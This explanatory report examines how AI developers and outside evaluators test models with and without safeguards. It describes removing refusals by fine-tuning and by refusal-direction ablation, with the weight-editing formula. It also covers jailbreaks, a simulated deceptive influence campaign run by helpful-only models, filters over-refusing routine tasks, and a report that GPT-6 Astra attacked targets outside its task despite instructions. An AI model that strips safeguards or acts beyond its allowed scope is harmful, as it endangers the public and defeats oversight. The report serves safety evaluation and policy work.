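When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to steal them, and the developer cannot revoke access afterwards, as OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges. Users have fine-tuned numerous such open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review by an international group of experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers have begun to adopt training methods that resist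 such changes, but that evaluators still find it hard to measure how well safeguards hold up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

For a model that stays on the company's servers, the unrestricted score is better read as a measure of how much harm the model could do if its safeguards fail, not how likely they are to fail. Two companies' models could both score 70% without safeguards, even if one company's filter stops nearly every dangerous request and the other's is easy to get around.

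Only tests of the released version can tell these companies apart, and those tests sometimes reveal odd failures. Wintermute and colleagues also wrote 46 fictional tasks that concealed a real hazard, such as a request to produce a protein that turns out to be a toxin when someone inspects the attached file. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Products that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other (the correlation was 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to alarming words. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* reports that near-complete refusal lowered the predicted risk on the original prompts, but not on prompts reworded to get around it.

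### The case for publishing both results

Bowen and colleagues conclude that companies should publish both pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluations. They describe four possible combinations of results and draw a different lesson from each.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Refuses consistently | Probably safe to offer online or as an open-weight model |
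| No dangerous capability found | Often complies | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous capability found | Refuses consistently | May be safe to offer online with restrictions; the weights must stay secret and secure |
| Dangerous capability found | Often complies | Not ready for any release without stronger safeguards |

Readers need results from both models to judge the risks. If a company reports only that the released model refuses dangerous requests, readers cannot tell how much harm a theft of the weights could do. They also cannot tell whether online access to the released model is acceptable if the company reports only that the unrestricted model has dangerous skills.

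The decision is less clear-cut than the table makes it look. Someone has to choose the score at which a capability counts as dangerous, and both tests can miss things. Bowen and colleagues describe each result as a lower bound, because a better prompt may draw out more ability and a new jailbreak may defeat safeguards that had held. Finding no dangerous capability therefore doesn't prove that the model has none. This matters most in the top row, where the recommended freedom is greatest and a developer cannot take the weights back.

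### Four models from 2024

To show how the scheme would work, Bowen and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no helpful-only versions of these models, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from a benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its questions test knowledge relevant to weapons but look innocent enough that released models almost never refuse them.

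For the second measurement, Bowen and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the multiple-choice questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone building a chemical weapon might ask. They kept the 39 that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, classified as unsafe. They then used StrongREJECT, an automated grader, to score whether each model had complied.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests |
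|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | About 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | About 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is the limit, GPT-4o falls in the bottom row of the earlier table and needs stronger safeguards before any release. OpenAI could offer o1 online but would have to guard its weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even as open-weight models. A test of capability alone would have rated o1 and GPT-4o alike. If the limit is 80%, all four models pass, but GPT-4o's readiness to comply is still a reason to worry about its successors.

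These results should not guide anyone's view of the models. FAR.AI's own summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, calls the 60% limit and a matching 20% limit on compliance arbitrary. With 39 questions, a compliance rate of 10–15% means a model complied four to six times. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 39 runs from about 6% to 27%, so the true rates for the three apparently careful models could be above or below 20%. GPT-4o's 50% is clearly above that limit, though GPT-4o was also the only model answering requests it had written itself. A score of 55% on one chemistry quiz is weak evidence for publishing the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since the quiz leaves out biology, hacking and everything else the model might do.

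The lack of helpful-only versions is a more basic weakness. Choosing the right answer from four is easier than writing out a working procedure, so the quiz may not measure the skill that refusals hide. Bowen and colleagues partly checked this on Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, which they made helpful-only by fine-tuning them on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. The multiple-choice scores barely changed. The 8-billion-parameter model's score went from 54% to 52%, while its refusal rate on the open-ended requests fell from 80% to 8%. This supports using the quiz to estimate what a helpful-only model knows.

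The open-ended answers gave weaker evidence that refusals had been hiding knowledge. If they had been, the share of correct answers should have jumped once the refusals stopped. Instead, it fell from 18% to 15% for the 8-billion-parameter model and rose for only one of the five models. The automated judge was also unreliable. It marked 18% of one original model's answers correct, although it also counted 84% of the questions as refused. Bowen and colleagues say they have more confidence in the multiple-choice results. That may be right, but it means that in their case study they never directly observed a released model's refusals hiding a dangerous answer.

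### Objections, replies and proposals

One objection is that a company needs only one good argument for safety. If the unrestricted model cannot do anything dangerous, its refusals don't matter, and if the safeguards are reliable, its hidden abilities don't matter either. Bowen and colleagues reply that evaluations should also inform plans for later models and for when the safeguards fail. This reply is persuasive for regulators, who have to think beyond one release, but the objection still has some force for a single decision about a weak model.

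Critics also say that capability tests underestimate what a model can do. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend a generous safety margin. They concede that their scheme is designed to address misuse by people and offers limited help with a model that deceives its testers.

The last objection is a practical one, that a company building a helpful-only version creates the model a criminal would most like to steal. Bowen and colleagues answer that strict security and limited access can manage the risk. This is their weakest reply, because they also cite security failures as a reason to make the measurements. The danger is greatest for a company that would otherwise never have made such a version. The objection hardly applies to an open-weight model, since outsiders can build a helpful-only version of it anyway.

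They propose that companies report a model's dangerous capabilities without safeguards, its refusals with safeguards in place, and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks and fine-tuning. At a minimum, companies should tell the public whether a model crossed a stated threshold, as Anthropic was already doing for Claude 3 and 3.5. Where details would help an attacker, the company should give them confidentially to a government institute, which would publish a summary. Governments should also be able to test the helpful-only version themselves.

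In the early-2025 survey of company reports, OpenAI's report on o1 came closest to this standard, with detailed results from both kinds of test. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the safety-trained version. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) still describes misuse assessments as often opaque. This opacity may keep hazardous details private, but it makes independent checks difficult.

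### Measuring the gap

Open-weight models allow the comparison that the case study could not make, because a researcher can test the same model before and after removing its refusals. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that does this. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between the two versions, and estimate those capabilities by multiplying two numbers:

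effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP questions × compliance with dangerous requests

A model with 80% accuracy that complies with half of the requests scores 0.40. To measure compliance, the toolkit uses 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. To measure accuracy, it compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its answer and picks the most likely letter. This gives an answer even when the model's most likely response is a refusal, so there are no refusals to count on multiple-choice questions.

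The toolkit removes refusals in two ways. One is fine-tuning, here on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other, refusal ablation, needs no training. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The toolkit averages the activations for harmful prompts, does the same for harmless ones and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, r, that is associated with refusing. The toolkit then edits each weight matrix W that feeds into the activations, so that it can no longer push them along that direction:

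W′ = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

Llama 3's biology results before and after fine-tuning on the 51 requests appear below. The products and gaps are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | Compliance | Effective dangerous capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
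| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.1) | 83% → 82% | 39% → 81% | 0.32 → 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy at any size, so Meta's safety training had left the knowledge in place and mainly suppressed compliance. The smallest and largest models look almost equally harmless with safeguards on, scoring 0.01 and 0.03, but the largest scores twice as high as the smallest once the safeguards are removed.

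Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. The smallest and largest models support this, but the 70-billion-parameter models break the trend because they already complied fairly often before fine-tuning. Part of the increase among the small models also comes from the fine-tuning, which worked less well on them. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the gap widens with size partly because the larger models had more refusals to remove. Before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion version complied with 75% of the dangerous biology requests and the 72-billion version with 21%.

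Fine-tuning on harmless data had a similar effect. After training on 1,000 examples with only safe responses, many of them refusals, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 86% of the dangerous biology requests, up from zero. A company that adapts an open-weight model for ordinary work could therefore remove its safeguards by accident.

Multiplying accuracy by compliance can give too high an estimate. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of four-choice questions right, so a model that knew nothing but complied with every request would score 0.25. The estimate is also too high if a model answers dangerous requests less well than it answers the innocent-looking quiz questions. A direct test would need realistic dangerous requests with answers written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such benchmark, and they warn that publishing one could be a serious security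 risk.

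## How do developers test helpful-only versions before release?

Outsiders can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and compare the result with the original. When a model stays on the company's servers, the developer has to make the comparison or arrange for someone else to do it. Anthropic documents this work most fully, and its system cards from 2026 show how it uses test scores to make decisions about release.

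### Which version takes which test

Anthropic tested several safety-trained snapshots and several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, as well as the release candidate, the finished version it intended to ship. Testing during training lets the company watch dangerous skills develop and lets outside experts start work before the final weights exist.

Anthropic normally runs its tests on the final snapshot. It made exceptions for Mythos 5.1 because refusals tended to lower scores in expert red teaming, uplift trials and automated tests about known biological weapons. Several of the published scores on these tests therefore come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The automated tests about designing new biological sequences used the final version. These tests resemble ordinary data analysis, so refusals were presumably less of a problem.

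| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Expert red teaming in biology and chemistry | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Several scores from the earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Automated tests on new biological sequences | Final version |
| Simulated influence campaign | Helpful-only variant for skill, fully trained version for refusal |
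| Malicious coding and computer use | Final version, without the production filters |

Readers have to piece this table together because Anthropic's accounts of the testing are inconsistent. Anthropic states in its summary of the weapons findings that every evaluation in that part of the card used the final snapshot, but its description of methods two pages later contradicts this. All the scores appear under the name "Claude Mythos 5.1", so nobody outside the company can tell which ones belong to the helpful-only version.

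### From several scores to one finding

Snapshots of a model can score differently on the same test, so the developer has to decide which score to use. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved on each automated test of biological skill. It treats this score as an estimate of the model's maximum ability.

Suppose a company has decided in advance that any score above 0.80 deserves attention. In this invented example, two safety-trained snapshots score 0.70 and 0.68, the release candidate scores 0.66, and a helpful-only snapshot scores 0.83. The average is 0.72, which is below the threshold, but the helpful-only score is above it. If the other three versions scored lower only because they refused some of the questions, the average understates the capability the company wanted to measure.

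Taking the highest score from four snapshots tends to overstate the ability of any one of them, because scores vary by chance from one run to the next. In a safety test, overstating ability is better than understating it. The highest score also doesn't show which snapshot achieved it, so readers can't use the published number to work out how much the refusals mattered.

A high score on one test does not put a model over a capability threshold. Anthropic sets a "benchmark of notable capability" for each automated test, but its thresholds come from its Responsible Scaling Policy and describe help in the real world. The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are:

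- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use a known weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model could stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon of that kind.

No test measures either of these directly. Anthropic makes a judgement based on the release candidate's results, the trend across earlier snapshots and the reports of human testers. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, one team gathered the evidence for Opus 4.6, a second team criticised it, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer received the result, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided. Mowshowitz thought the formal tests no longer revealed much and that Anthropic was relying on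 general impressions. He still agreed with the decision to release the model, and considered every other developer's system worse.

His criticism also applies to how Anthropic assesses whether its models could automate AI research. The company used to set tasks that a model would have to pass before it could plausibly speed up such research greatly, so failure suggested that a model lacked that ability. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of these tasks. Anthropic published the scores for comparison but no longer relied on them, and it did not run the tests for Mythos 5.1. Its main evidence about Opus 5 was that its staff used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing them. The company ran the Opus 5 tests on an earlier snapshot that it considered representative, and the tests did not require a helpful-only model.

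Not every model goes through the full procedure. Anthropic may skip expensive work with human participants when a model does not push the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its assessment. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests of biological skill and did no dedicated red teaming on chemical weapons. This is sensible if Anthropic judges the frontier correctly, but it has to make that judgment before it has evidence from the human tests.

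### Known weapons: question sets and agent tasks

A question set requires the fewest resources of any kind of test. Anthropic uses one called the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of multiple-choice questions that include images. Human experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Anthropic considers any score at or above that notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

Small differences between models mean little on this test. When the company updated its software for running the questions, Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. The gap between experts and current models is much larger than these changes, so they don't affect that comparison.

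Agent tasks are closer to real work, because the model has to carry out a long job with tools instead of picking an answer. Two of Anthropic's agent tasks concern planning how to acquire a dangerous virus. Anthropic developed them with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and two consultancies, and regards an overall score above 0.80 as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 in July. Because one of each model's two scores is so close to 0.80, it would be unwise to conclude much from whether a model falls above or below that threshold.

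A third automated test, which examines whether a model can design DNA fragments that would get past the checks DNA suppliers run on orders, is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 had succeeded for 7 of 10 viruses on at least one screening method, and in September that Mythos 5.1 had met all five of the grader's criteria for 1 of 10. The company described success differently in the two cards, so these results do not show a sudden loss of skill.

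The definition of "high concern" also changed. In July, a model had to evade every screening method for only one virus to reach that level, but in September it had to meet every criterion for all ten viruses on all methods. Neither model reached even the lower level of concern. Anthropic doubts that the scores show whether the designs would work in practice, and it plans to drop the test.

Based on these results and its wider testing, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges in the executive summary that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but is less firm in the detailed findings. There it writes that the model may cross the threshold, that certainty is difficult, and that it has conservatively treated earlier and weaker models as having crossed it.

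The decision matters more than the wording because it triggers safeguards, including real-time classifiers, rules about who can be exempted from them, payments for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. Once these are in place, the company sees less need to establish exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is reasonable for a company deciding what to do next, but it leaves outsiders without a clear answer about what the model can do.

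### New weapons: expert judgement

Automated tests also suggest that Mythos 5.1 is very good at some of the work of designing new biological agents. In one harmless-looking task from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. The data are unpublished, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.

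Anthropic gave the final version of Mythos 5.1 eight attempts. It passed the company's first benchmark, the 75th percentile of the human participants, on both prediction and design. One attempt at prediction beat the best human. Anthropic concluded that the model matched the top performers in that job market on this kind of task.

The experts who worked with the helpful-only snapshot were less impressed. They developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated how much it had helped on the scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third called it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of the company's models a 4, which would mean it was equal to a world-leading specialist.

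The three chemists may have disagreed so widely because some prompted the model better than others. In 2022, some of OpenAI's testers saw little of what Nathan Labenz found remarkable in GPT-4, and he blamed their prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most out of a model. The chemists may also have worked on different problems or applied different standards.

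The written comments are more informative than the ratings. Testers reported that the model:

- rarely had a new idea and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it;
- developed whatever approach the user proposed, even a poor one, and gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them;
- presented guesses as figures and sometimes made errors of a factor of ten or more;
- almost never invented a citation, but occasionally misrepresented what a real paper had found.

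People who knew the subject caught these errors, while others carried them forward. This matters for CB-2, which concerns whether the model can replace an expert, because a model hasn't replaced an expert if only an expert can spot its mistakes. When a group of Anthropic's staff scientists tried a similar exercise for the first time, reviewers also rated their plans only marginally feasible.

Anthropic therefore concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the CB-2 threshold. The company observed these weaknesses in both the helpful-only snapshot and the final model, but they were probably stronger in the snapshot, which modestly reduced its confidence. Anthropic also gave the public version the broader biological safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5, which restrict some legitimate research.

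Anthropic had much less evidence for its decision about Opus 5. The model's scores on the automated biology tests matched or slightly exceeded those of Mythos 5, and no experts had tested it. To distinguish the two models, Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a protein-design project. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical related protein.

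Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice and got stuck checking its own work both times. In one attempt it produced 17 unranked designs after giving up on part of the goal, and in the other it produced none and went silent for the last eight hours.

The failures are striking, and a question set would never reveal failures of this kind. But three runs, only one of them by Mythos 5, cannot establish how often either model would finish such a project. The conclusion also influenced Anthropic's decision to release Opus 5 with the same level of biological protection as Opus 4.8, without the broader restrictions it had applied to Mythos 5's public counterpart.

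When Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September, Anthropic did apply the broader restrictions. It again treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators that tested the model before release: Frontier Design and METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

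### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

Experts can rate how useful a model seemed, but a trial with a control group can show how much better people do with it. Anthropic's best-known example is its trial for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. The trial used the same weapons-planning design as the company's other trials, with one control group and two groups that also had a Claude model without safeguards.

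According to the Claude Opus 4 system card, the average scores were roughly as follows.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% |

The people with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the control group, a difference of about 38 percentage points. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for stronger protection, so as a precaution it released the model under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards and security measures.

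The groups in these trials had only eight to ten members. In a group of nine, one person whose score rose from 20% to 80% would raise the average by almost 7 points. Chance could therefore explain part of the 38-point difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it. A more serious limitation is that the graders marked written plans, and the trial did not test whether participants could have carried out their plans and produced a working weapon.

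Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1, but the results it reports for human participants include no comparison with a group that lacked the model. Instead, it describes a defensive exercise by Frontier Design Group. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams included experts in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists.

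The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic takes this as a sign that generalists with the model can largely make up for missing expertise. Results from five teams could hardly support a stronger claim. All the teams had the model, so the exercise could not measure uplift. Seven of nine participants believed the task would have been impossible without the model, but this was not tested.

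### An influence campaign with simulated targets

The two versions differed most clearly on the influence campaign, which the helpful-only model carried out and the fully trained model refused. The task is to run a deceptive social media campaign over several simulated weeks. The model creates accounts, publishes posts and tracks the results, while the simulation bans some accounts and limits how fast it can post. In one scenario the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to deepen divisions within a country.

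Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty and reports the median score at the hardest level. The maximum is 32.

| Helpful-only version | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The company has two thresholds for harmful manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the practical steps in a campaign that would normally need several skilled people. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run the whole operation with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships with its targets, exploit their trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

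In July, Anthropic described the helpful-only Opus 5 as "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". In September, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company classified the result as inconclusive, saying the model was at or near the ceiling of what the simulation can measure. Because Claude simulated the targets, the test also could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or change their minds.

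Both reasons are sound, but the second applied just as much in July. A low score on a simulated campaign is still useful, because a model that cannot manage the accounts and the schedule is unlikely to run a real operation. A high score doesn't show whether the campaign would persuade anyone. The test can therefore help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish one, and it will soon be unable to do even the first, because the newest models score near the top. The company is working on a more realistic replacement. Anthropic placed the helpful-only Opus 5.5 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

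### OpenAI's worst-case training

OpenAI has compared versions with and without safeguards since GPT-4. Its most thorough published work on the question is the study of gpt-oss by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, who tried to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model by modifying its published weights.

OpenAI's method, malicious fine-tuning, goes further than making a helpful-only model. OpenAI removed the refusals, then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on hacking puzzles. Testing Anthropic's helpful-only snapshots shows what a model can already do when it complies, while OpenAI's method tests what somebody else could turn the model into, which matters much more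 once the weights are public.

Wallace and colleagues then found that, even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High" for both biology and cybersecurity. "High" is the level in OpenAI's safety policy that triggers stronger safeguards, and in biology it resembles Anthropic's CB-1. Compared with other developers' open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed that the model had not reached "High", and these findings contributed to the decision to release it.

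The comparison with o3 is reassuring only because o3 was itself below the threshold. Otherwise, being weaker than o3 would not be a good reason to publish a model's weights, because people could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, where the company could watch for misuse and close accounts. The comparison with other open-weight models could justify a series of releases that each add a little to what is already public but together add a lot.

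OpenAI set a demanding standard by acting as the attacker and using its own staff, software and computing power. Few attackers could have matched those resources in 2025. But nobody can recall published weights, so OpenAI's estimate of what an attacker could do also has to hold against people who will have better training methods and cheaper computers several years later.

### Google and the public Apertus project

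Other developers have published less that allows a comparison. Google's report on Gemini 1.5, which covered only the safety-trained version, allows none.

Apertus, a public project led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, takes almost the opposite approach to publication and releases its models' weights, training data, code and the written principles that guide their behaviour. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5, which comes in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Before release, the project manually evaluated the models in nine areas, from weapons and offensive hacking to health advice and the defamation of private people.

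Most usefully for this purpose, Xu and colleagues publish each model at each stage of its later training. The smaller model has five versions: the base model, one after training on example answers, one after reinforcement learning, one after preference training, and the final model. The larger model has four. Anyone who accepts the terms of use can download them, ask each one the same questions, and see at which stage refusals appear and whether accuracy changes at the same point. At Anthropic or OpenAI, only employees and invited testers could do that.

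A model from an early stage is not necessarily helpful-only. If the example answers include refusals, the model will start learning to refuse at that stage, well before the final training on the project's principles. The example answers are also public, so a researcher can check them for refusals. Comparing stages would still mix the effect of refusals with the effects of everything else that changed between them.

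The table compares what these developers tested and what they let the public see.

| Developer and model | Versions tested | Main tests | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Safeguards removed for the uplift trial | Weapons planning with a control group | Average scores and the decision to strengthen safeguards |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | Automated biology tests; influence campaign | Highest score across snapshots on the biology tests; median scores for the campaign |
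| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Earlier helpful-only snapshot and final version | Question sets, agent tasks, expert red teaming, influence campaign | Scores and expert ratings, not always with the version that produced them |
| OpenAI, o1 (2024) | With and without safeguards | Dangerous capabilities and refusals | Detailed results for both |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (2025) | Safety-trained, helpful-only and maliciously fine-tuned | Biology and cybersecurity | Method, scores and the weights of the safety-trained model |
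| Google, Gemini 1.5 (2024) | Safety-trained, as far as the report covers | Dangerous capabilities and refusals | Results for the safety-trained version |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Released models and their training stages | Standard benchmarks, safety tests and manual evaluations | Results, weights from each stage, data and code |

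## Who outside the developer gets access, on what terms and at what risk?

Claude and GPT, unlike Apertus, stay on their developers' servers, so outsiders see a new version early only if the developer grants them access. The terms of that access affect what they can find. An expert will learn less from four days with a model that refuses half the questions than from a month with a helpful-only version.

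*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the terms of access into the depth of access to the model, the information that comes with it and the time allowed. At the shallowest depth, black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next token, or permission to fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and alter the model's internal states and test its classifiers separately.

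In this scheme, access to a helpful-only model or to a model with its classifiers switched off counts as black-box access, because the evaluator still only sends requests and reads responses. An evaluator with deeper access may still be given a model that refuses requests. But an evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune the model on any data can remove the refusals without the developer's help, much as FAR.AI did to Llama 3 with 55 examples.

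### Customers and reviewers

Customers and reviewers usually get a nearly finished model with its safeguards on. The developer wants to know whether the product is useful, and has little reason to show them an unrestricted version. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that in June 2026, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with a "small group of trusted partners" and delayed the wider release at the US government's request. Waymark's preview of GPT-4 was an exception, because it gave Nathan Labenz a model that hardly ever refused.

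Customers also get little information, and Labenz had to guess which model he was using. Whether customers may publish depends on their contract and on how much they need the developer's goodwill.

Some customers keep a less restricted version for their own work. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos to trusted organisations, but Mythos 5.1 still has its refusal training, so it is not a helpful-only model. The Center for AI Safety goes too far in describing Mythos as "the version of the model without safeguards".

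Governments can also cut off this access. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred non-citizens from using Mythos and its public counterpart, Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let Fable 5 search for security flaws. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 at the end of June.

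### Contracted red teamers

Developers recruit specialists to look for particular dangers. These specialists are the most likely to get a version explicitly described as helpful-only, as the biologists and chemists Anthropic recruited did with Mythos 5.1. The work can be brief, as it was for OpenAI's GPT-4 testers, who spent 10 to 40 hours each.

The developer normally publishes the results as a few paragraphs or a table in the system card. It chooses the testers, the model version they test and the findings that appear. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements and written rules of engagement among the usual legal protections, and these can stop testers from publishing their own accounts. This keeps hazardous details private, but it also means readers have to rely on the developer's summary. Much of what the public knows about the GPT-4 programme comes from testers who spoke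 to journalists after the release.

### Independent evaluators

METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, design their own tests and publish reports under their own names, but they depend on the developer for access. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had access for a week or less. They argue that evaluators with up to three weeks can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, build tools for the model or repeat failed runs.

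Evaluators also get different amounts of information. Some can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which helps them tell a refusal from a lack of ability. For one evaluation, OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a confirmation takes the developer little effort and reveals almost no secrets, but METR could not use it to check how OpenAI had run its own tests.

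Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. For most evaluations, at least 20 business days counts as appropriate, roughly four times what the Claude Sonnet evaluators had. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which they match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

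Their list of black-box methods includes helpful-only models and switched-off classifiers, so an evaluator could ask for either without going beyond the depth of access they match to "best practice". This is their interpretation of the Code, and they expect the standards to change. A company could also meet the 20-day standard but give evaluators only a model that refuses harmful requests, which would make the extra time much less valuable.

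### Government institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests models for national security risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, and developers also supplied versions with reduced safety guardrails.

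"Reduced" could mean that the developer switched off a classifier, left out refusal training, or relaxed the rules on one subject but kept them on others. As a result, nobody outside the agreements can tell how close these versions are to being helpful-only.

The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, where officials can compare a model's answers with secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also claimed this advantage for state evaluators in 2024. The public may never see the results. US companies take part by choice. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House kept participation voluntary when it finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities before release.

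AISI, a research organisation within the British government, also relies on voluntary agreements, but it publishes many of its findings on its website. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI was one of the evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a government institute does not necessarily get more time than other evaluators.

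### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

One finding that depended on this kind of access came from AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before the model's public release, the institute tested whether it would attack targets outside the scope of its task. The test was run with the cyber classifiers switched off, in a simulation that touched no live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results.

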